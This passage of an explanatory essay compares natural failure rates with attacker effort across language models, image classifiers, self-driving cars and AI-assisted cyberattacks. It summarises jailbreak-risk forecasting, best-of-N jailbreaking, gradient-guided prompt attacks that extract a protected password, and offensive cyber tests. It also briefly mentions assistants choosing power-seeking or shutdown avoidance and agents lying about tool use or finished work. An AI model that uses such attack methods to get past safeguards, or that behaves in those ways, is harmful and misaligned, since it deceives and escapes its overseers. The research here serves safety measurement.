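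Extreme value theory, the statistics of the highest and lowest values in large samples, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, which has a straight tail on these scales.

A straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent of the best query's probability by the same factor. Suppose the best of 100 queries works with probability 10⁻¹⁰ and the best of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁸. The factor is then 0.8, so the exponent should be −6.4 for 10,000 queries and about −5.1 for 100,000. The best of those 100,000 would work about once in 130,000 tries, although a tester who sent each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

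### How good the forecasts were

The main experiment covered instructions for ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. The team discarded queries that already contained the key ingredient or step, because a real attacker wouldn't know it. They then measured how likely four models were to give a particular harmful answer. They used a small sample of the queries to forecast the risk from the worst query, and checked the forecast against a much larger sample.

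When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of sample sizes they tried, 72% were. Their method fits a line to the top ten scores, and they compared it with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

| | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in worst-query risk, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
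| Share of worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error in behaviour frequency, in powers of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error in aggregate risk, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate because it gives a developer false confidence. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within one power of ten, the rest must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000. Many of the probabilities were so tiny that even an error this large made little practical difference.

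Most of these figures refer to one exact sentence, such as a one-line recipe for a poisonous gas, because calculating a model's probability of writing a given sentence takes little compute. But a model can give the same help in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for the key ingredient or step. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, though over a smaller range, up to 10,000 queries.

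The method also works for harm without an attacker. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 sets of instructions that a business might give an assistant, then asked the assistant multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. They acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not predict what an assistant does in practice.

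All the forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and the misuse forecasts also assume that attackers don't adapt. A forecast for 90,000 queries therefore applies to someone who writes all 90,000 in advance and doesn't revise them in response to the model's answers.

### Queries missing from the test

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the error in these forecasts into three parts. The first is noise from which queries happened to be in the test. It usually makes the forecast too high, which fits the finding that only 34% of the worst-query forecasts were too low. The second arises when the true tail curves away from the straight line, and it can push the forecast in either direction. The third arises when the test lacks a rare and dangerous kind of query that later turns up in use, and it makes the forecast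 too low.

Their main example is a password game in which each query tries to make the model reveal a secret password it has been told to protect. Most of the queries follow ordinary jailbreak templates, but 0.32% come from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a search program that repeatedly swaps pieces of a prompt, using the model's internal calculations to choose swaps likely to extract the password. A random test set of 44 queries contains none of these about 87% of the time, while the larger set of 891 that represents deployment nearly always contains at least one. When the test set contains none, the straight line describes only the templates and misses the most effective attacks.

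The researchers chose the proportion of 0.32%. An attacker with the search program could send only the prompts it produces, and no forecast based on the templates would predict the results. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecasting method can predict a model's response to rare inputs from common ones if the common ones carry little information about the rare ones.

The forecasts can also be too low for prompts that real people wrote. Schwarzer and Niekum used messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one set of prompts, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

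They also prove that, with enough queries, two query distributions that are almost identical by standard measures can have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart. Showing that test queries closely resemble real ones on average therefore does not show that the forecast will hold.

They propose retraining the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. In the password game, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the most dangerous query far less likely to work. The retraining needs examples of the rare kind of query, so it doesn't help with an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

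### Repeating one prompt

Jones and colleagues compare different queries, but an attacker may instead send a single promising prompt over and over. Success then depends on that prompt's own elicitation probability. If it is one in 10,000, the attacker needs 10,000 tries on average. A tester who sends the prompt 500 times has a 95% chance of seeing no failure.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate such probabilities with importance sampling, the correction that driving researchers use for crashes. They make an unsafe version of the model that often gives harmful answers, then weight each answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. The method can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly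 sampling the original model.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), blend the original model with an unsafe version in varying proportions. Harmful answers are common when the unsafe version dominates the blend and become rarer as its share shrinks. On a logarithmic scale the decline is roughly a straight line, which they extend to estimate the original model's rate of harmful answers. They tested this on prompts that Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, had refused 100 times in a row. The method identified which prompts would get a harmful answer at least once in 100,000 tries as accurately as repeated sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer samples. They observed the straight line in one model, and it may not hold for others.

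When failures are very rare, the judge's false alarms can far outnumber them. If a failure occurs once in a million replies and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for every real failure.

A developer can use these methods to estimate how long an attacker would have to repeat a known prompt to get a failure, but not how long the attacker would take to find a better prompt.

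### Trying many variations

Many automated attacks randomly change a request's spelling or capitalization, among other things, and send new versions until one works. Researchers call this best-of-N jailbreaking. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ with a single average value of p overestimates the success of these attacks because requests differ in difficulty. The easy ones succeed early, and those that remain are harder than average.

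Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this by assuming that the chance of success per try varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If S(n) is the share of requests that succeed within n tries, then for a large number of tries N,

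S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)^α,

where α is a number estimated from the results so far. The smaller α is, the more slowly the difficult requests give way.

Suppose 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.4. The formula predicts that 84% will succeed within 1,000 tries. If every request had the same chance of success on each try, the figure would be 99.99%. Feng and colleagues used results from 100 tries to predict success within 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

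In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, which attack worked best depended on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text worked less often on the first try than a more sophisticated attack called ADV-LLM, but overtook it after 15 tries.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the formula's constant α. He argues that α drifts as the number of tries grows, because difficulty follows a different curve, with fewer extremely resistant requests than Feng and colleagues assume. If he is right, a forecast with a fixed α will underestimate an attacker who makes a very large number of tries. His own formula, which has five adjustable numbers, extrapolated successfully from 100 variations to 10,000 on small open models, and the result held with two automated judges. Most of his experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which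 a chatbot user can't do, though a similar pattern appeared when he changed the prompt's letters.

Both models describe an attacker who picks variations at random, without learning from the results. Biroli says his model does not cover attacks that improve a prompt step by step.

### Locks that click

Step-by-step improvement can greatly reduce the number of tries. If one code in a million opens a six-digit lock, a thief who guesses blindly needs about 500,000 guesses on average. If the lock also clicks whenever a digit is right, the thief can find the digits one at a time, with at most 60 guesses. Testing random codes would give the same success rate for both locks.

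Some failures stay rare even when people look for them, because a near miss looks no different from any other wrong answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a kind of digital fingerprint. If the failure is producing one particular hash, the chance that a random input causes it is easy to estimate, at about one in 2²⁵⁶, but nobody knows a feasible way to find such an input.

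Language models usually reveal more information that can guide a search. ARC's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs* (2024) tests ways to estimate how often small models produce a chosen word or word fragment when fed random text. The true rates ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so random sampling would usually not have produced the chosen output even once. The best methods used the model's internal calculations to steer towards inputs that made the output more likely, then corrected for the steering to estimate the natural frequency. One of them adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the program that wrote the strongest attacks in the password game. The same kind of search can therefore help a tester estimate how rare a failure is and help an attacker cause it more often than it would occur naturally.

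*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. It argues that testers should search through the sequences of actions an agent might take, excluding those that are too unlikely, rather than run the agent a few times and count failures. The search found unsafe sequences that ordinary sampling missed. Excluding very unlikely sequences keeps the result tied to what the agent might really do, while an attacker's search need not have this limit.

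### The nearest error in an image

Geometry precisely explains why guided search needs so few tries to find failures in image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared the errors that appear when random noise makes a picture grainy with those that appear when an attacker makes a tiny, carefully chosen change.

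A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so it corresponds to a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. Gaussian noise adds a small random amount, with standard deviation σ, to every number. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, so that the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of the boundary. If a share μ of noisy pictures are errors, the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is

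d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For an error rate of one in a million, d is 4.75σ.

A typical noise sample, by contrast, has a length of σ√150,528, or about 388σ, which is about 82 times the distance to the nearest error. It still almost never produces an error, because the noise is spread over every dimension and only movement towards the boundary matters. Noise usually moves the picture by about σ in that direction, while an attacker who knows the direction can make the whole change along it.

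The distance grows very slowly as errors become rarer.

| Share of noisy pictures that are errors | Average number of random tries to get one | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 2.33σ |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 4.75σ |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 6.00σ |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 7.94σ |

Reducing the rate of random errors from one in a million to one in 10¹⁵ makes them a billion times rarer, but it moves the nearest error only 67% further away, which gives an attacker slightly more work.

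Real classifiers don't have perfectly flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several neural networks. For each test picture, they found the amount of noise that caused errors 1% of the time, then used a guided search to find the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction. In one example, the formula predicted the nearest error at a distance of 0.081, and the search found one at 0.159.

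The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends the argument to boundaries of any shape. For a given error rate, the errors are furthest from a typical noisy picture when they fill a half-space. So if one noisy picture in a million is an error, at least half of all noisy pictures lie within 4.75σ of an error. The theorem doesn't bound the distance from the clean picture to an error, and it doesn't guarantee that an attacker can find the errors that are nearby.

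The half-space pattern also has exceptions. Ford and colleagues examined a handwritten-digit classifier that other researchers had trained to resist small deliberate changes. It did resist them, but it correctly identified only 78.2% of noisy digits, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary classifier.

### From images to text

The formula doesn't apply to prompts. Noise can change every pixel slightly and leave a picture of a cat recognizable, but text changes by whole words or characters, and replacing one word can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. Ordinary users' messages also don't cluster around a single prompt the way noisy copies cluster around a picture. An attacker has no reason to stay near any starting point, since a completely rewritten request is just as useful as a slightly altered one.

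Feedback still helps an attacker. Someone with a copy of the model can calculate which replacement word makes a harmful answer more likely, as Greedy Coordinate Gradient does. A chatbot user sees only the replies, which give weaker feedback.

An early experiment measured both the effort needed to attack a text system and the system's failures in ordinary use. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, built a filter for a program that continues stories (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). The filter, a small language model by today's standards, had to reject any continuation in which a character gets hurt. The team then improved it by adversarial training, in which contractors wrote passages with injuries that the filter missed and the team retrained it on those passages.

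Some contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the filter's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a miss without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a miss with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Misses among 2,447 ordinary injuries | 2 | 2 |

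The training roughly doubled the attackers' work, but the ordinary failure rate did not clearly change. An intermediate version of the filter missed 3 of the 2,447 injuries, a difference from the other versions that could easily be chance. Even with 100,033 labelled story passages, the team couldn't tell the versions apart by their ordinary failure rates, so a developer who measured only those would have concluded that the training achieved nothing.

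The ordinary test was also a poor guide to how easy the filter was to beat. The original filter missed about one passage in 50,000 on that test, but a contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes to write one it missed.

How long an attack takes depends on who is attacking. Contractors tended to submit borderline injuries, especially against the later filters. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant ones, partly because they searched differently. So a doubling of the contractors' time doesn't mean a more skilled attacker would also need twice as long.

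### Inferring one number from the other

A failure's natural frequency sets an upper limit on the effort needed to cause it. If the failure occurs with probability p in ordinary use, an attacker who can imitate ordinary use needs at most about 1/p tries on average. A developer who finds a failure once in 500 conversations can conclude, without a red team, that one person could cause it in an afternoon. Similarly, to the extent that the forecasts for repeated and varied queries are accurate, they show what an attacker can achieve without learning anything, which is the least a cleverer attacker could achieve.

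There is no matching lower limit on the number of tries. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations may take an attacker a million tries or ten, depending on whether it is rare because it requires an unusual subject, which the attacker can choose, and on whether near misses help the attacker find it. For failure B, the upper limit of 10¹⁵ tries is too high to show whether 50 hours of work would be enough.

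Attack effort is an even weaker guide to natural frequency. A guided search can find failures that are "too rare to ever come up in practice", as Jones and colleagues put it, so a failure that is easy to cause on purpose may never happen by accident. A search that finds nothing also doesn't show that accidents are rare, because millions of ordinary users can stumble on a problem that no tester thought of.

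Making a model harder to attack can make it fail more often in ordinary use. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training, which made an image classifier harder to attack, also reduced its accuracy on pictures with very low contrast to 55%, compared with 85% for ordinary training. A camera can produce such pictures in fog or at dusk, with no attacker involved. Developers who want to know about both accidents and attacks therefore have to measure both, and for attacks they also need to know how many people are willing to make the effort.

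## Whether the frequencies can be measured and stay put

Anyone who weights failures by frequency needs a figure that they can measure and that will still be roughly right when engineers act on it. Accidents are easier than attacks in both respects. Car crashes leave police records, and traffic mostly changes slowly, while attackers hide what they do and can change their methods within days.

### Tuning simulated traffic to crash records

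Several of the driving experiments described earlier relied on invented probabilities. A group at the University of Michigan uses crash statistics instead. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) simulated the university's test track, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts, and filled it with simulated human drivers. Standard models of how people follow other cars and change lanes describe crash-free driving, so they produce no realistic crashes. To add human error, the team gave every driver a small chance at each step of briefly overlooking something nearby, such as another vehicle.

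The team adjusts these chances until the simulated crashes resemble real ones, using a method that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, set out. Let A(k, i) be the frequency of crashes of type k that error i causes at its current setting, and let I(i) be the factor by which the team changes the chance of that error. The predicted frequency of crash type k is then

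R(k) = Σ A(k, i) · I(i), summed over every error i.

A program chooses the factors that minimize the total gap between predicted and real frequencies. Suppose that overlooking the car ahead causes 40 rear-end crashes in the simulation, while overlooking a car in the next lane causes 10 rear-end crashes and 30 sideswipes. If the real figures are 60 rear-end crashes and 18 sideswipes, the team should make the first simulated error 35% more likely and the second 40% less likely.

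The formula is linear, so doubling the chance of an error should double the crashes it causes. This is wrong if a crash happens only when two drivers err at once. If each overlooks the other with probability p, both do so with probability p², and doubling p quadruples the crashes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption holds only for small changes. They keep each factor between 0.5 and 2, then rerun the simulation and recalculate until the results settle. This takes extra computing time, since an error that has to become eight times as likely needs at least three rounds.

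The tuned simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The team had tuned it to those records, so the match doesn't show that the simulation can predict anything new. They also had no real data for checking the simulated traffic's density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

The team could not tell from more tuning whether the mixture of errors is right. If inattention and late braking each cause 50 rear-end crashes and the real total is 120, the team could match it by raising either error by 40% or both by 20%. The choice matters if the self-driving car handles one error well and the other badly. Rare crash types also have little influence on the fit. If head-on crashes make up 1% of the total, leaving them out widens the gap no more than setting rear-end crashes at 41% instead of 40%, although head-on crashes may be far deadlier.

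The team then used importance sampling to test Autoware.Universe, a free driving program, and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. No plausible error in the tuning would change the conclusion that the program crashes more often than human drivers, but a twofold error could determine whether a car about as safe as a person is judged safer or less safe. The estimate covers only daytime driving in fair weather with a 30 mph speed limit. The program received the exact positions of other vehicles, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by detection failures.

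*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills. It had also passed 6 in 2025, but a different set. It now passed a test with cars cutting in, which it had failed before, and failed an unprotected left turn, which it had passed before. The team had changed how it selected the test cases, so the differences may come from the test rather than the software.

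### Counting crashes on real roads

A company with enough cars on the road can count crashes directly. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, which is 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers.

The comparison group is people driving passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways in the same counties, including drunk and tired drivers. Because crash rates vary within a city, Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are yearly averages.

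The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had injury crashes 81% less often than human drivers, and had crashes of any kind that people would normally report to the police 68% less often. The researchers had to judge which crashes people would report, and estimated that only 22% of 736 public-road crashes involving various companies' self-driving cars qualified. A looser definition could therefore have more than quadrupled the count.

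Reporting gaps affect simulations too. IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes go unreported. If Michigan's records have a similar gap, human drivers in a simulation tuned to those records will crash only about half as often as they really do.

Severe crashes are harder to measure because there are so few. Waymo found 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With a count of three, the true rate could plausibly be between a fifth and three times the observed rate. Even the top of that range would be about 85% below the human rate. Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a reliable one.

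### New cities, roads and software

A car's crash rate depends on how often it meets each situation and how well it copes there:

crash rate = Σ (share of miles in situation s) × (crash rate in s), summed over every situation s.

How often a car meets each driving condition changes from city to city. Suppose a car has 0.5 crashes per million miles in dry weather and 10 in heavy rain. Its overall rate is about 0.6 in a city where 1% of miles are in heavy rain, and 1.45 in a city where 10% are, even if the software and streets are the same. Engineers who know how common each condition is in a new city can calculate the rate before the car arrives, but only for conditions in which the car has already driven. Waymo's figures can't show how its cars handle snow, because the cities in the analysis get hardly any.

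The human crash rate in a city is also a poor guide to how a self-driving car will do there, as Waymo's results show.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Human drivers crash more than three times as often in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's crash rates in the two cities are similar. Waymo's highest rate is in Los Angeles, where the human rate is fairly low. Rear-end collisions make up about a sixth of human injury crashes and nearly half of Waymo's, so weighting a self-driving car's failures by the human mix of crashes would give these collisions too little weight.

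Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, but its published comparison leaves freeways out because it has driven too few miles on them. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco on 5 November 2026. Six days later California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, also citing a car that had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles. Similar incidents had led to a pause in May, and the company's corrections had not solved the problem. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so even a complete count of freeway crashes would have given these failures a weight of zero.

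New software changes the crash rate within each situation. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. Waymo pools all versions in its main analysis. It reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes at about 170 million, 220 million and 271 million miles. Each total includes all the earlier miles, so the matching figures are weak evidence that the crash rate is stable. If Waymo's crash rate had been twice as high over the last 51 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%.

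Separate figures for each version would take too long to collect. An estimate accurate to within about 20% needs roughly 100 crashes. At 0.67 crashes per million miles, that takes 150 million miles of driving, or about nine months at Waymo's pace in spring 2026. Waymo therefore relies on other tests to decide whether a new version is safe to release, and uses the crash record to check those decisions afterwards.

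### Conversations that outsiders can't see

Chatbot developers can estimate natural frequencies from their own users' conversations, as OpenAI does with Deployment Simulation. These conversations are private, so academics and governments generally can't repeat the measurement. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a study for OpenAI, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations, could be used instead. Its users agreed to share their conversations in return for free use of older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024.

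Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of the conversations and had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. They compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in real use. The estimates were off by a factor of 3.6 on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. When the judge could not see the models' private reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see, the average factor rose to 4.0.

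The real rates ranged over four powers of ten, so the public data could usually distinguish a common failure from a very rare one. They could not reliably rank two failures when one was only twice as common as the other. Within a single kind of misbehaviour, they ranked the models from worst to best moderately well (an average rank correlation of 0.57).

Estimates for six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use or about having finished work, had errors about 37 times as large as those for the other kinds. WildChat contains little agent work, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages. As people give AI longer tasks, a fixed collection from 2023 and 2024 will resemble real use less and less.

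Even a developer with complete logs has to remeasure the frequencies for each model, because some rates in OpenAI's logs changed severalfold between releases.

### How quickly attacks changed in 2026

No complete record of attacks exists, because officials and companies see only the ones that somebody notices and reports. The picture in Britain also changed within weeks. On 22 September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that no comparable rise in cyberattacks had appeared. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still seen no matching rise in the use of software flaws for attacks.

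Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The statements don't necessarily conflict, because one is about the use of software flaws and the other is about attacks that use AI. But an analyst relying on the evidence available in early November could have assumed a steady rate when AI-assisted attacks were already increasing.

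The NCSC attributed the rise to tools that let AI agents carry out attacks using cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It said the agents exploited no new weaknesses. An attacker can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Finding the targets' weaknesses therefore took much less effort, though the targets had not become weaker.

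*Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose nearly eightfold in about half a year, from fewer than 7 to about 52.

These figures don't show how much of the increase came from AI. Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve it, but the total doesn't count them separately. The figures also don't distinguish a rise in attacks from a rise in detection or reporting. The NCSC says the new tools are noisy and easy to detect, so defenders may notice a larger share of attacks than before. A count of breaches leaves out failed attempts, and one attack on a shared supplier could lead many companies to file reports. The British statement gives no count, so it can't supply a frequency.

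Laboratory tests measure attack effort more directly. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The institute had tested the two OpenAI models on a simulated company network that its staff had hardened, with no deliberately planted way in. Both models took over the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

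The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. A criminal would also have to get past the safeguards or steal the model, so $168 is not the price of breaking into a real company. But the test does show that one part of the attacker's work can be out of reach for one model and trivial for a later one.

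Such a fall in cost can greatly change an estimate of expected harm. Suppose 1,000 people would like to break into a certain kind of network. If doing so costs $50,000 and 1% of them would pay that, there are 10 successful attacks a year. If the cost falls to $168 and 60% would pay, there are 600. Someone who kept using last year's figure would underestimate the attacks by a factor of 60, even if they had correctly estimated the number of attackers and their willingness to pay.

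### Drift and response

Natural frequencies mostly drift. Traffic gets heavier, a city digs up its roads, or chatbot users take up new subjects, all for reasons unrelated to any particular failure. If a frequency grows by a constant factor g each month, an estimate will be wrong by a factor of k after

ln k / ln g months.

If a frequency grows 1% a month, an estimate of it will be off by a factor of two after almost six years. At the rate Japan's breach reports rose, assuming the rise was steady, that would take about two months.

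The frequency of attacks also depends on what defenders do and what attackers learn. When a developer blocks a jailbreak, the people using it may look for another, and failures that nobody was exploiting can become common. Brown and Cox showed that just learning the defender's estimates can change an attacker's choice. Repairing a car's braking fault, by contrast, doesn't lead pedestrians to search for other faults, so the estimates for the car's other failures still hold unless the repair affects them.

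Publishing a flaw can change its frequency even more suddenly. In the earlier example, 200 people a year wanted to cause failure B, and 10 of them would put in the 50 hours it took. If someone posts instructions that cut the work to five minutes and 80% of the 200 use them, 160 people will succeed. No trend in the earlier data would have predicted the jump, so measuring more often beforehand wouldn't have helped.

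Ordinary road users also respond to self-driving cars. Liu and colleagues point out that a car that brakes earlier or harder than other drivers expect may cause a rear-end collision. But those drivers aren't trying to crash, and they won't change their behaviour to get around a repair. These collisions will therefore show up in normal crash counts, and their frequency can stay fairly stable once people get used to the cars.

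The estimates need renewing at different times:

| Estimate | When to renew it |
|---|---|
| How often a car meets a given traffic situation | About once a year, and before entering a new city or type of road |
| How often a car fails in that situation | Before each software release that affects driving, with crash counts as a later check |
| How often a chatbot fails in ordinary use | At each new model, and every few months as users and features change |
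| How much effort an attack takes | After each new safeguard, published attack or more capable model, including other companies' models |
| How many people attempt an attack | Continuously where there are reports, and immediately after a flaw becomes public |

The intervals for natural frequencies are rough and depend on how much error is tolerable. A failure a thousand times as common as another will probably still be more common next year, while two failures with similar frequencies may switch order within months.

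A fixed testing schedule isn't enough for attacks, because a developer who tests every January could miss a model released in February that makes the attack ten times cheaper. SaferAI's estimates of cybercrime, which describe the AI of late 2025, were already a year old when the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone applying them to attackers with access to such a model would first have to re-estimate attack success and the number of attempts.

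## What each measure says to repair first

A developer with 300 known failures and time to fix 40 can use estimates of each failure's frequency, or of the damage an attacker could do with it, to decide which to repair first. The repair order that best reduces failures occurring by chance can protect poorly against an attacker who will look for whatever failures remain.

### Two sites and one budget

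In *Nature plays with dice* (2009), Golany, Kaplan and colleagues worked out how to divide a limited budget between sites that need protection. They assumed that each extra unit of money reduces the possible damage at a given site by the same amount. Under that assumption, it is best to concentrate the money where it reduces expected damage most when the threat is chance, but to spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites when the threat is a strategic opponent.

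Suppose site 1 stands to lose 100 units and site 2 stands to lose 80. Each unit of spending removes 4 units of loss, and the defender has a budget of 10. A storm will hit one of the sites, site 1 with probability 0.2 and site 2 with probability 0.8. A unit spent on site 1 then lowers the expected loss by 0.8 (0.2 × 4), and a unit spent on site 2 lowers it by 3.2. The whole budget should go to site 2, where the possible loss falls to 40. The expected loss is

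0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52.

An attacker who can choose the site would hit site 1 and cause a loss of 100, just as if the defender had spent nothing. To limit the attacker, the defender should first spend 5 units on site 1, which lowers its possible loss to 80, the same as at site 2. Splitting the other 5 units equally then lowers both losses to 70.

| Plan | Loss if site 1 is hit | Loss if site 2 is hit | Expected loss from the storm | Most an attacker can inflict |
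|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 on site 2 | 100 | 40 | 52 | 100 |
| 7.5 on site 1, 2.5 on site 2 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2.4 on site 1, 7.6 on site 2 | 90.5 | 49.5 | 57.7 | 90.5 |

The last plan divides the money in proportion to each site's expected loss before any spending (20 for site 1 and 64 for site 2). Golany and colleagues note that proportional spending is common but matches neither of their solutions. In this example, it does worse than the first plan against the storm and worse than the second against the attacker.

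Putting everything on one site is best against the storm only because the effect of spending is linear. If each unit instead removed a fifth of the loss remaining at a site, the best plan against the storm would split the budget too, with about 2.4 units on site 1 and 7.6 on site 2. The best plan against the attacker would put 5.5 units on site 1 and 4.5 on site 2, so the two plans would still differ, but by less.

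Engineers may not have time to fix every failure on a list, and the two measures value a partial fix differently. Suppose three jailbreaks each produce the same weapon instructions. Blocking two leaves the worst case unchanged, because an attacker can use the third. If the failures are instead three equally common and equally harmful accidents, preventing two of them prevents two thirds of the harm. A developer worried about attackers may therefore do better to look for a cause that the three jailbreaks share, even if removing it takes longer than writing two patches.

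### When the threat could be either

The defender may not know whether to expect a storm or an attacker. Let m be the probability that the threat is strategic. Spending everything on site 2 then gives an expected loss of

(1 − m) × 52 + m × 100 = 52 + 48m,

while the spread plan gives 70 in either case. The two are equal when m is 0.375. Below that, the defender should concentrate on site 2, and above it, the defender should spread the money.

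A compromise between the two plans doesn't help. Until the two sites are level, each unit moved from site 2 to site 1 raises the expected loss from the storm by 2.4 and reduces the loss an attacker can inflict by 4. Moving units is worthwhile only if m is above 0.375, and then it is worth moving them until the sites are level.

The defender therefore doesn't need a precise value for m. A defender who thinks m is between 5% and 20% can concentrate on site 2 without further research, but one who thinks it is between 30% and 45% has a reason to investigate. The threshold also depends on the other numbers, and would fall to about 0.29 if the storm's chance of hitting site 1 were 0.3.

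### Between the average and the worst case

The formula with m is one of several measures that lie between the average and the worst case. Another starts from the natural distribution, p, but allows that real inputs may follow a different distribution, q. The weight is the largest expected loss over every q within a chosen distance of p. A larger distance moves the measure from the expected loss under p towards the worst case among inputs that can occur naturally. Brown and Cox's set of attacker probabilities works the same way, except that the defender lists the possibilities instead of choosing a distance.

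A common way to define the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

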